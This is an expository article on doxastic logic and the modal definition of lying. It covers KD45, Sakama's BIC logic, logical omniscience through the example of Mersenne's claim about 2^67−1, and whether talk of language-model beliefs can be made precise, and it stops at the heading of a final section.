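# Logical omniscience, explicit belief and the logic of lying in neural networks

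## Belief as a modal operator, and what a neural network offers in its place

Doxastic logic is the branch of modal logic that deals with belief. It adds an operator B to ordinary logic, so that Bφ means "the agent believes that φ". Philosophers use B to define notions that depend on what someone believes, such as lying. Economists and computer scientists use it, usually alongside an operator for knowledge, to reason about players in a game or machines on a network. People often talk about the beliefs of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the logic that would make this talk precise was developed for a very different kind of agent.

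Medieval logicians already had rules for reasoning about what someone knows or believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), modern formal work began with G. H. von Wright in 1951, and most later work builds on the possible-worlds account of belief in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

### Possible worlds and accessibility

A possible world is a complete way things could be, with every question of fact settled. An agent's beliefs fit some of these worlds and not others. In the textbook *Logic 2*, Schwarz imagines someone whose only substantial belief is that there are seventeen types of parrot. Every world with seventeen types of parrot fits that person's beliefs, whatever else is true in it. Each further belief shrinks the set of worlds that fit.

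Logicians call a world accessible if it fits an agent's beliefs. The agent believes a sentence when it is true in every accessible world. If the sentence is true in some accessible worlds and false in others, the agent has no opinion about it.

To make this exact, a logician builds a model out of a non-empty set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R between worlds, and a valuation V, which fixes for each atomic sentence (a sentence with no logical parts) the worlds in which it is true. Writing wRv means that world v is compatible with what the agent believes in world w. R has to be a relation, and not just one set of worlds, because what the agent believes is itself a fact that can vary from world to world. "Not" and "and" work inside each world as they do in ordinary logic. The clause for belief is:

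Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v such that wRv.

When there are several agents, each has its own relation and its own operator, written B_a for agent a. These models are named after Saul Kripke, who gave them their present form in 1963.

Informally, we start with beliefs and use them to pick out worlds, but the formal definition starts with worlds and a relation and derives the beliefs from them.

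### A model with three worlds

This example is a variant of one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman named Zoe cannot see into a yard and wonders what is in it. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard". The yard is empty, but Zoe hears clucking from next door and thinks it comes from the yard. She has no information about dogs.

| World | Hen (p) | Dog (q) | Worlds accessible from it |
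|---|---|---|---|
| w₀, the actual world | no | no | w₁ and w₂ |
| w₁ | yes | yes | w₁ and w₂ |
| w₂ | yes | no | w₁ and w₂ |

Nothing in the last column leads to w₀, so Zoe has ruled out the world she lives in. This is how the model represents a mistake.

In w₀, Bp is true because there is a hen in both accessible worlds, although p itself is false. Zoe believes neither q nor ¬q (the sign ¬ means "not"), because there is a dog in w₁ and none in w₂. Two atomic sentences yield sixteen different claims about the yard, counting logically equivalent sentences as one. Zoe believes four of them: that there is a hen, that there is a hen or a dog, that there is a hen if there is a dog, and the trivial truth that there is a hen or there isn't. She takes the negations of these four to be false and has no opinion on the remaining eight.

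Zoe also has beliefs about her beliefs. She believes p at both w₁ and w₂, so BBp is true at w₀. She does not believe q at either world, so B¬Bq is also true at w₀. She believes that her belief about the hen is correct, because the sentence "if Zoe believes there is a hen, there is one" is true at w₁ and w₂, but that sentence is false at w₀, the actual world.

Zoe's belief set contains all the sentences she believes at w₀. It is infinite, since one can keep adding "or" and "believes that" to make new sentences, but three worlds and six links between them determine every sentence in it. Suppose she now hears barking from next door and makes the same mistake again. World w₂ is then no longer accessible, and q joins her belief set. Fewer accessible worlds mean more beliefs, and if no world were accessible, every sentence would count as true in all accessible worlds because there would be no counterexample.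 Zoe would then believe everything, including contradictions.

Standard logics of this family fix the atomic sentences at the outset and treat them as exactly the questions the agent considers, so Zoe can neither learn a new concept nor fail to think of an old one. This model has no atomic sentences about foxes, so if foxes become relevant, someone has to build another model.

### The system KD45

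Some of what Zoe believes is specific to her yard. Other patterns in her beliefs hold for any agent with this kind of model, and the system KD45 collects them. It contains the tautologies of ordinary logic and modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ, where → means "if … then"), plus four axioms and one more rule. The sign ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as p and ¬p together.

| Name | In symbols | In words | What it requires of R |
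|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes an implication and its "if" part believes its "then" part | Nothing |
| D | ¬B⊥ | The agent never believes a contradiction | Some world is accessible from every world |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | The agent believes that it has the beliefs it has | If wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | The agent believes that it lacks the beliefs it lacks | If wRv and wRu, then vRu |
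| N | If φ is a theorem, so is Bφ | The agent believes every theorem of the system | Nothing |

K follows from the clause for belief. If an agent believes φ and believes φ → ψ, then both are true in every accessible world. Because these worlds obey ordinary logic, ψ is also true in every one of them, so the agent believes ψ.

N holds because a theorem is true in every world of every model of the right kind, and so in the accessible ones. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) warn against confusing this rule, which they state for knowledge, with the formula φ → Bφ, under which an agent would believe everything that is true. Zoe's yard is a counterexample to that formula, since there is no hen in it and she does not believe that there is none.

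K and N together imply closure, meaning that an agent believes whatever follows logically from what it believes. For example, an agent that believes "p and q" also believes the theorem "if p and q, then p" by N, and therefore believes p by K. The same argument works for a conclusion that needs a thousand premises, with K applied a thousand times.

Textbooks write D, the axiom of consistency, either as the formula in the table or as Bφ → ¬B¬φ, which means that an agent that believes a sentence does not also believe its negation. The two are equivalent in KD45, but only because of K and N. By closure, an agent that believed both φ and ¬φ would also believe the contradiction "φ and ¬φ", which the formula in the table forbids. Without closure, an agent might hold both beliefs without believing the contradiction.

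Axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. For 4, suppose the agent believes φ at w. Any world two steps from w along R is also one step away, because R is transitive, so φ is true there. The agent therefore believes φ at every world one step from w, which is what BBφ requires. For 5, suppose the agent does not believe φ at w. Then φ is false in some world u accessible from w. Because R is Euclidean, u is accessible from every world accessible from w, so the agent does not believe φ in any of those worlds either.

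Logics of belief deliberately leave out the axiom, found in logics of knowledge, that whatever an agent knows is true, because an agent can believe something false. Fagin and colleagues give the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, even though the son does. Fred "knows" that his son is clean only in the loose sense that he believes it.

KD45 is a common choice for belief, but some of its axioms are disputed. Hintikka endorsed axiom 4, while Wolfgang Lenzen raised objections to it. Axiom 5 is more controversial because it gives the agent a complete overview of its own information, which is a natural assumption for the hyper-rational players of game theory but a strong one for anyone else. A logician who rejects D, 4 or 5 can drop it by relaxing the matching condition on R. However, K and N hold for every R, so changing R cannot remove them.

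Fagin and colleagues also prove that the sentences derivable in KD45 are exactly those that are true at every world of every model that meets the three conditions on R. They prove, too, that for a single agent every such model is equivalent, from any one of its worlds, to a model shaped like Zoe's. That model has one actual world and a non-empty set of worlds accessible from every world, so in this logic having beliefs means having such a set.

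### What a language model consists of

A neural network is a large numerical function that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that someone wrote. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the networks that produce text work. The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens in the text, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it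 might give "be" the highest probability. To write a longer text, the system picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the computation again.

A language model has three kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the weights on the network's connections, which then normally stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from its context, the text it is given, so a different context produces different activations. The third kind is the probabilities for the next token.

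Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Posttraining then turns it into something like a chatbot, using curated examples of prompts and responses and human rankings of its answers.

An older symbolic program might store "there is a hen in the yard" as a line in a database, and a programmer could delete the belief by deleting the line. Neural networks instead use what Millière and Buckner call distributed representations, patterns spread over many units, with no built-in place for a given sentence. A network's activations exist only once it has a context, so they are at most a candidate for what the model believes on that occasion.

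The output probabilities look more promising, since degrees of belief can be expressed as probabilities, but they attach to tokens rather than claims. If a model gives "hen" a probability of 0.6 after the words "In the yard there was a", that is an estimate of how likely the text is to continue with "hen", and the text may be a nursery rhyme rather than a description of a real yard. Millière and Buckner, reporting an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, call the gap between the probability of a token and confidence in a claim an intractable "bridging problem".

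It would be premature to conclude that a language model has no beliefs. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the trained model does. Millière and Buckner warn against this inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. We also don't identify a person's beliefs by reading them from a list in the brain.

### What would give B a meaning here

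The logic requires a set of worlds, not a list, and someone outside the agent may supply that set. Fagin and colleagues do this when they apply a knowledge operator to computers on a network. The designer ascribes knowledge to the machine, which does not have to compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it. Fagin and colleagues usually count a world as possible for an agent if the agent would have the same information there as it has now.

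That method of selecting accessible worlds does not work for belief. It selects the worlds where the agent has the same information as in the actual world, so the actual world is always included. The agent can therefore be ignorant but never mistaken. Language models can produce falsehoods that one would like to be able to call mistakes, so belief needs a different way of selecting worlds.

One candidate is behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict what it does by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view for language models, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, base an experiment on it, with an encouraging result for the most capable models. However, they infer only a degree of belief about one yes-or-no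 question at a time, whereas a set of worlds would settle every question at once.

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough for belief. The sceptics in Millière and Buckner's survey regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, or at best a useful fiction. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models do have beliefs, because people are literally right to say that a chatbot answered their question, and answering a question requires beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, but doubt that these amount to beliefs, since the models' answers change with the wording of the prompt.

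The shifting also matters for the logic, because a belief set belongs to a particular agent at a particular moment. Zoe is obviously the agent in her case, but for a language model Smolin and Wilder list several candidates from the literature: the base model, a single instance of it running on a particular text, or the model while it adopts a certain persona. The moment is just as hard to pin down. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a few added sentences of context can change a model's apparent beliefs far more readily than a person's or an animal's.

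So anyone who writes Bφ about a language model has to answer two questions that did not arise in Zoe's case. Which agent does the B belong to, and what in the weights, activations or output makes one world accessible to that agent and another not? Can anyone answer these questions in a way that gives B a meaning for a language model?

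## What the modal definition of lying assumes about belief

Someone who says something false by mistake is not lying, so a definition of lying has to mention what the speaker believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, addresses it to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it is true. The statement does not have to be false. The usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, which makes the statement true, but Pablo still lied by the traditional definition.

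Philosophers have objected to each of the four conditions and proposed many alternatives. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, translated twelve definitions from this literature into a modal logic of belief and intention. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, concentrate on the two that the philosopher James Mahon considers best, one of which is the traditional definition, and work out what follows from them.

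### A logic of belief, intention and communication

Sakama and colleagues call their logic BIC, after belief, intention and communication. It keeps the operator B_a and adds two more. I_a φ means that a intends φ, and C_ab φ means that a communicates φ to b, in speech or by any other method. The new operators work in the same way as B_a, each with its own accessibility relation.

Belief obeys KD45. Intention and communication obey K, D and N, but not 4 or 5. As a result, nobody intends or communicates a contradiction, and anyone who communicates "p and q" also communicates p. Bridge axioms link the three operators. Agents believe that they have the intentions they have and lack the ones they lack, and the same goes for what they communicate. They also intend to communicate whatever they communicate, so slips of the tongue cannot happen in this logic.

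With ∧ for "and", the definition says that a lies to b on the sentence σ when three things hold together:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

A speaker lies if they communicate σ, believe that σ is false, and intend the hearer to believe σ. A speaker is sincere if they simply communicate σ and believe it. If the speaker communicates σ but has no opinion about it, Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that shows no concern for the truth.

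Zoe wrongly believes that there is a hen in the yard and has no opinion about dogs. She could do all three to a neighbour. The table assumes that she wants him to believe her.

| Act | Conditions | What Zoe says |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ | "There is a hen in the yard" |
| Lie | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ | "There is no hen in the yard" |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ | "There is a dog in the yard" |

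The yard is empty, so her sincere statement is false and her lie is true, as Pablo's was.

Only lying requires an intention to be believed. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may tell clients to buy stocks with no idea whether they should and no interest in whether they believe it. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product does want the customer to believe the praise. Sakama and colleagues call the salesperson's case intentional bullshit, and they define intentional sincere communication in the same way, by adding I_a B_b σ to the conditions.

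Mahon's other definition covers liars who cannot hope that the hearer will believe the statement itself. Suppose a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an informant, and tells that man that there are no informants in the organisation. The man knows this is false, so the boss can only want him to think that the boss believes it, and the intention becomes I_a B_b B_a σ. Mahon's definition allows either intention, or both, and the results about lies below hold for each.

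### One belief in the definition, a whole belief set in the operator

The definition mentions exactly one of the speaker's beliefs. To decide whether Zoe's denial of the hen is a lie, we need to know only whether she believes that there is a hen and what she is trying to achieve. Her other beliefs could be inconsistent. The traditional definition requires no more than this, and in ordinary life we don't check people's beliefs for consistency before we accuse them of lying.

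All the stronger assumptions come from the belief operator, B. Sakama and colleagues choose a B that obeys KD45, so every liar's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, free of contradiction and fully open to introspection. They could have written the same definition with a different operator, as some of their colleagues have.

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* defines a lie as uttering p while knowing that p is false. It uses a standard logic of knowledge, in which whatever an agent knows is true, so a lie can never be true by accident. Under this definition, Pablo did not lie about the cemetery, because what he said happened to be true.

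In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), Icard, Bourgne and colleagues programmed a version of Pablo's story with another substitute for B. Their Pablo has a belief base, a finite list of facts he accepts, and the program treats him as believing that anything the list does not support is false. He is honest if the list supports what he says and dishonest otherwise. As they point out, the program therefore cannot represent a speaker who believes neither σ nor ¬σ, and so cannot represent bullshit. In terms of possible worlds, their Pablo always has exactly one accessible world. If Zoe had a list with only the hen on it, her remark about the dog would be dishonest in the same way as her denial of the hen.

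*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) also keeps the KD45 operator, but it leaves out intention and sorts announcements by the speaker's belief alone. An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if the speaker believes ¬φ, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. These are the same three cases as in BIC, with "bluffing" in place of "bullshit", and they depend on the same assumptions about belief.

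### Which axioms the theorems need

Sakama and colleagues prove more than forty propositions in their logic. This table lists those that depend most directly on the speaker's beliefs, with the main axioms for B that each requires.

| Result | Axioms for B |
|---|---|
| No lie is sincere | D |
| Nobody can lie on a tautology | D |
| Two lies make a lie on the conjunction | K and N |
| Liars believe that they are lying | 4, with bridge axioms |
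| Bullshitters believe that they are bullshitting | 5, with a bridge axiom |
| Nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs | 4 and 5 |
| Communicating a tautology is always sincere | N |

#### Consistency

If a statement were both sincere and a lie, the speaker would believe both σ and ¬σ. Axiom D, in the form Bσ → ¬B¬σ, excludes this. Sakama and colleagues instead list the axiom as ¬B⊥, and deriving the first form from it requires K and N. So unless one adopts the stronger first form as an axiom, even the claim that lies are insincere depends on closure.

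If D is dropped altogether, intentional sincere communication, lying and intentional bullshit still cover every statement that the speaker intends the hearer to believe. By ordinary logic, the speaker either believes the statement, believes its negation but not the statement, or believes neither. Bullshit also stays separate from the other two, because its definition requires that both beliefs be absent. But without D, a speaker can believe both the statement and its negation, which makes the statement both sincere and a lie.

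If K and N still hold, a speaker who believes both σ and ¬σ believes everything, as Zoe would with no accessible worlds. Everything the speaker wants others to believe is then both a sincere statement and a lie, and bullshit becomes impossible. If K and N are dropped too, this overlap can be limited to the sentences on which the speaker has contradictory beliefs.

An agent can lose D by accepting what someone says. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, models hearers who believe whatever they are told. Accepting a sentence cuts the hearer's links to all worlds where it is false. Suppose there is a hen in the yard in both of Zoe's accessible worlds, and someone truthfully tells her there is none. She loses her links to both worlds and so believes everything. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that such a hearer ends up believing a contradiction exactly when the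 hearer already believed the opposite of what was said, so they leave D out of their axioms for lying. In a paper of his own, van Ditmarsch gives two ways to keep D. The hearer can ignore news that contradicts an existing belief, or can give up the old belief and accept the news.

D also helps rule out lying to oneself. Someone who did so would believe ¬σ while intending to believe σ. Because of D, intending to believe σ includes intending not to believe ¬σ, so they would intend to lose a belief they have. Sakama and colleagues assume that people do not intend this, an assumption they call rational balance, which makes lying to oneself impossible. Bullshitting oneself remains possible. Without D, a self-deceiver could aim to believe σ and go on believing ¬σ, which is close to how some philosophers describe self-deception.

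A tautology is a sentence that is true whatever the facts are, such as "there is a hen or there isn't", so its negation is a contradiction. Anyone who lied on a tautology would have to believe that contradiction, and D rules this out. This seems right for the hen example, since it is hard to imagine a person who believes that there neither is nor isn't a hen. But the paper uses the same symbol, ⊤, for every tautology, including ones that nobody could recognise at a glance. Treating them all alike again requires K and N, because it assumes that an agent who believes the negation of any tautology also believes ⊥.

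#### Closure

Suppose a job applicant can neither type nor do technical writing and lies to an employer about both. It seems obvious that he has also lied in claiming to have both skills. The proof nevertheless needs closure in four places:

- The applicant communicated each claim, so he communicated the conjunction.
- He believes that each claim is false, so he believes that the conjunction is false.
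- He intends the employer to believe each claim, so he intends the employer to believe both.
- The employer, in every world that fits those intentions, puts the two beliefs together.

The hearer's beliefs, like the speaker's, must therefore be closed under logical consequence. Without K and N for his own beliefs, the applicant could think each claim false and have no view about the conjunction. People are unlikely to miss such a short inference, but K and N apply to inferences of any length.

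Someone who lies about one part of a conjunction also lies in asserting the whole. If the applicant can type, says so sincerely and lies only about the writing, he has still lied in claiming both skills, though by the definition he was sincere about the typing. Because of closure, a single utterance can count as several acts, one for each sentence that follows from it.

Bullshit behaves differently, because two bullshit claims can together make a lie. Imagine a salesman who knows that only one of two toasters has a guarantee but has forgotten which. He tells a customer that the first toaster has a guarantee and that the second has one too. He has no opinion about either claim, so each is bullshit. But he believes that they are not both true, so their conjunction cannot be bullshit. If he wants the customer to believe him, the axioms make the conjunction a lie. This verdict is reasonable,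 but it holds only because BIC treats what a speaker communicates as closed, and Sakama and colleagues concede that some may find this too strong.

#### Introspection

In BIC, a liar always believes that he is lying. One bridge axiom implies that he believes he is communicating σ, another that he believes he intends to deceive, and axiom 4 that he believes that he believes ¬σ. K and N then combine these into the belief that he meets all three parts of the definition. If axiom 4 fails, a speaker can believe that σ is false without being aware of that belief, so he can meet every condition in the definition without recognising his statement as a lie. If a bridge axiom fails, he may be wrong about what he is saying or what he is trying to achieve.

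Conversely, anyone who believes that he is lying is lying in this logic, although proving this also requires D and 5. Suppose someone did not believe ¬σ. By 5 he would believe that he did not believe it, and by D he could not also believe that he did. The same reasoning works for his intentions and communications, with bridge axioms in place of 5. The theory therefore does not cover people who feel guilty and wonder afterwards whether they really lied.

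Axiom 4 also rules out sincere uses of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" (Moore's paradox). A sincere speaker would believe that it is raining and, by 4, believe that he believes it. He would also believe that he does not believe it, and D forbids holding both of these beliefs. Without 4, he could say the sentence sincerely.

Axiom 5 is the counterpart of axiom 4 for bullshitters, who are defined by beliefs they lack. It implies that they believe they lack these beliefs, and so believe they are bullshitting. Together, the two axioms imply that every agent has a definite and correct opinion about whether it holds any given belief. Since nobody can be undecided about whether they believe something, nobody can bullshit about whether they believe it.

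Strangely, Zoe is bullshitting if she says "There is a dog in the yard", but lying if she says "I believe there is a dog in the yard" and wants the neighbour to accept that, because by axiom 5 she believes that she has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch noticed the same thing in his own system and would prefer to call both statements bluffing, so he adds a stricter definition that removes the reference to the speaker's own belief before classifying the announcement. This change still keeps axiom 5. An agent that obeys axioms 4 and 5 cannot wonder whether it believes something, though people sometimes wonder whether they believe in ghosts or still believe in a marriage.

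### Blind guesses

The rule N has its oddest effect on sincerity. BIC has matching rules for the other two operators, so agents believe every theorem, communicate it to everyone and intend everyone to believe it. A tautology σ therefore always meets the conditions for intentional sincere communication. Sakama and colleagues state this as a proposition near the start of their paper.

Consider a student who has to decide whether a formula with twenty atomic sentences is a tautology. A full truth table would have 1,048,576 rows. She tosses a coin and, because it comes up heads, tells a classmate that the formula is true. Anyone who applied the definitions in their everyday sense would call this bullshit, since she has no idea either way. In BIC, the verdict depends on the formula:

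- If it is a tautology, she was sincere.
- If it is a contradiction, she did not communicate it at all, because D holds for communication too.
- If it is neither, and she has no information about the facts it describes, her guess was bullshit.

She has done the same thing in each case. The classification turns on a fact of logic that she does not know.

Now suppose that she made an error in her working, became convinced that the formula was false, and told her classmate it was true to mislead him. This is a lie in the everyday sense. But if the formula is a tautology, her statement is sincere under BIC, and she could not have lied about it. She would have been sincere even if she had kept quiet, because agents in BIC communicate tautologies without doing anything. Sakama and colleagues also prove that no agent can withhold a tautology.

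The problem extends beyond lies about tautologies, which are rare and which Sakama and colleagues describe as meaningless. Together, K and N also make an agent believe whatever follows from his ordinary beliefs. For example, a sudoku puzzle has a single solution, which follows from the printed numbers and the rules. Suppose a man has read the numbers and knows the rules but has not begun to solve the puzzle. Purely as a guess, he tells a friend that the top left square contains a 7, and hopes that the friend will believe him. Under BIC, he already believes the solution, so he is sincere if the square contains a 7. If it contains any other number, he believes that it is not a 7 and is therefore lying. BIC cannot classify his statement as bullshit in either case, although it is.

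### How the logicians treat the problem

Sakama and colleagues know that these results come from K and N, which make agents believe every theorem. They call this logical omniscience and describe it as a fundamental difficulty of Kripke semantics. They say they will not pursue it, but in their conclusion they list it as an important limitation and leave a more expressive logic to future work. The choice is defensible because their aim is to compare lies with bullshit, withheld information and half-truths, and most of those comparisons involve short inferences that real speakers do make.

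van Ditmarsch makes the same choice, and his reason brings out what it costs. He distinguishes two ways of being mistaken. A speaker may believe p when p is false, as Zoe does about the hen. His logic represents this without trouble, and it separates such a speaker from a liar, since she says what she believes. Alternatively, a speaker may believe p, believe that if p then not q, and confidently assert q. To explain that, he writes, one would need a theory of bounded rationality, that is, of agents with limited powers of reasoning, and he does not attempt one.

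In KD45 the second speaker believes ¬q, because it follows from two of his other beliefs, and by axiom D he does not believe q. He communicates q and intends his hearer to believe it. He meets all three conditions for lying, so a speaker who has honestly failed to put two beliefs together counts as a liar.

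## Logical omniscience and where it comes from

A speaker who fails to draw a conclusion from two beliefs can count as a liar in KD45, because agents in a possible-worlds model believe everything their beliefs entail. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true. These worlds include every world accessible to an agent that believes φ, so the agent also believes ψ.

The same goes for any number of premises, or none. However long the proof of ψ is, the agent never has to find it. This is the logical omniscience that Sakama and colleagues set aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the basis for the main complaint against logics of this kind, that they idealise human reasoning too much.

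### The separate forms of closure

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) lists seven conditions that make up omniscience. The table restates four of them for belief and adds a fifth, that beliefs combine into conjunctions. Jago's other three either reword closure under entailment or are special cases of it. The last two columns show which conditions hold for two imaginary agents.

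| Condition | What it requires | Threshold believer | One-sentence believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in valid sentences | The agent believes every logical truth | Yes | No |
| Closure under entailment | If φ entails ψ, believing φ brings belief in ψ | Yes | No |
| Closure under equivalence | If φ and ψ entail each other, believing one brings belief in the other | Yes | No |
| Closure under believed implication (axiom K) | Believing φ and φ → ψ brings belief in ψ | No | Yes |
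| Closure under conjunction | Believing φ and believing ψ brings belief in "φ and ψ" | No | No |

The threshold believer believes a sentence when its credence in that sentence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, is at least 0.75. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) contains an example with four equally likely worlds, which could be the four suits of a face-down card. The agent believes that the card is not a club and that it is not a heart, each with credence 0.75. Its credence that the card is neither is only 0.5, so it does not believe the conjunction. Axiom K also fails in this example. "If the card is not a club, it is neither a club nor a heart" is false only if the card is a heart, so the agent believes this implication. It also believes that the card is not a club, but not that the card is neither a club nor a heart. The agent still believes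 everything that any single belief of its entails, because a sentence is never less probable than one that entails it.

The one-sentence believer believes "there is a hen in the yard" and nothing else, not even "there is a hen or a dog in the yard". It satisfies K only because it believes no implication that K could apply to.

Two pairs of conditions each give full closure. One is belief in valid sentences together with K, which is how KD45 gets full closure. The other is closure under entailment together with closure under conjunction, at least for an agent with some beliefs. The agent can join all its premises into one sentence, which entails the conclusion. Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest condition and says it implies all the others. That is true if the premises can be several beliefs taken together, but the card example shows that it is false if closure under entailment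 covers only one premise at a time.

The card gives one reason to reject closure under conjunction, that small risks of error add up. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) gives another, that grasping a proposition uses up attention, memory and computing capacity, so an agent may be able to grasp each of two propositions but not both together.

Even closure under equivalence is too strong. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III believed England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France". William, who died in 1702, had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he believed the longer sentence. A logic in which beliefs are sets of worlds cannot distinguish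 the two sentences, because they are true in the same worlds.

### Mersenne's mistake

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p up to 257 for which he said 2^p − 1 is prime. According to Archibald's *Mersenne's Numbers*, Mersenne stated this as a claim about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, because each prime of this form yields a perfect number. The list wrongly includes 67, which one later author took to be a misprint for 61, a correct value. Archibald calls this absurd, because in 1647 Mersenne wrote that 2^67 − 1 is prime and gave a rule to support it. The rule covers primes that exceed an even power of 2 by at most 3, and 67 is 2^6 + 3.

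The number is composite, which means that it has other divisors. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved this in 1876 without finding any factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, is more cautious and writes only that Lucas's calculations indicated it. Cole then found the factors:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

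In a famous story, Cole presented this result by silently multiplying the two factors on a blackboard, and told a colleague that finding them had taken "three years of Sundays". Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces the story to Eric Temple Bell, whom historians consider unreliable, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Now apply the modal definition of lying to Mersenne:

1. He believed the ordinary rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers.
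2. Those rules entail that the two factors multiply to 2^67 − 1, and so that the number is not prime.
3. By closure, he believed that it was not prime.
4. He told his readers that it was prime and wanted them to believe it.

So he lied. A more general version of step 3 is that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) knows all its theorems. Parikh (2007) calls this absurd in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*.

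Mersenne cannot have checked the number. He himself wrote that all time would not be enough to tell whether a number of 15 or 20 digits is prime, and this one has 21. Corry still finds that he was certain of his list. He was therefore probably sincere, and nobody would call the claim a lie, though a harsher critic might call it bullshit.

One can avoid this verdict within the possible-worlds framework, but only awkwardly. One could deny that Mersenne believed the rules of arithmetic. One could say that he believed both that the number was prime and that it was not, but this violates D, and by closure he would then believe everything. Or one could treat "2^67 − 1 is prime" as an atomic sentence with no connection to multiplication. Mersenne would then simply be mistaken, as Zoe is about the hen. But this works only if the model leaves out the rules of arithmetic, because there is no possible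 world in which those rules hold and the number is prime.

Mersenne could have avoided another error in the list without a long calculation. Corry reports the historian Stillman Drake's reconstruction of the rule behind the list, which is that p differs by 1 from a power of 2 or by 3 from an even power of 2. The prime 61 fits this rule because it is 64 − 3, so if Drake is right, Mersenne overlooked a simple consequence of his own rule. No other prime up to 257 fits the rule but is missing from the list.

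### Defences of the idealisation

Hintikka knew in 1962 that people miss consequences of what they know, especially complicated ones. He kept his rules and argued that the operator stands for something other than knowledge or belief in the everyday sense. Others have defended closure in a similar way, and it is quite reasonable on some of their readings of the operator. In the definition of lying, though, B has to stand for something the speaker can act on, because liars choose what to say based on what they think is true.

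#### Implicit belief

One can read Bφ as "φ follows from what the agent believes, whether or not the agent has worked it out". Closure is then true by definition. This reading suits a network designer who ascribes knowledge to machines and does not need them to compute it. It suits security less well. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that designers of secure systems want to reason about attackers who cannot factor large numbers, but an omniscient attacker would already know the factors.

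Under this reading, Mersenne believed that his number was composite, but the belief had no influence on what he wrote. Anyone who sincerely asserts false arithmetic would also meet the belief condition for lying. *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* describes the implicit reading as the most common response to omniscience, but argues that it has serious problems as an account of what people ought to believe. It develops two narrower notions, accessible belief and stable belief. Accessible belief fits the definition of lying better, since no argument available to Mersenne led to the factors.

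#### Commitment

Hintikka's own defence appealed to what a person can reasonably maintain. Suppose someone claims to know p but not whether q, and there is an argument from p to q that they would accept. Hintikka called this position indefensible, because it would be irrational to maintain it after hearing the argument. For belief, Bφ would then mean roughly that the agent is committed to φ.

Jago objects that "an argument they would accept" does not match what the logic can prove. Almost anyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a theorem of the logic. Conversely, some theorems are too long for anyone to read, and some logicians reject steps that the standard logic allows. Requiring only that a logical proof exists would make the match exact, but the defence would then be circular, because it would justify closure by saying that q follows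 from p. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Max Hocutt had criticised Hintikka for this decades earlier.

Even if the idea could be made to work, commitment is not the belief that a liar needs. Mersenne was committed to withdrawing his claim if someone showed him Cole's multiplication, but he would have learned something from it, unlike a liar who already knew the factors.

#### The ideal reasoner

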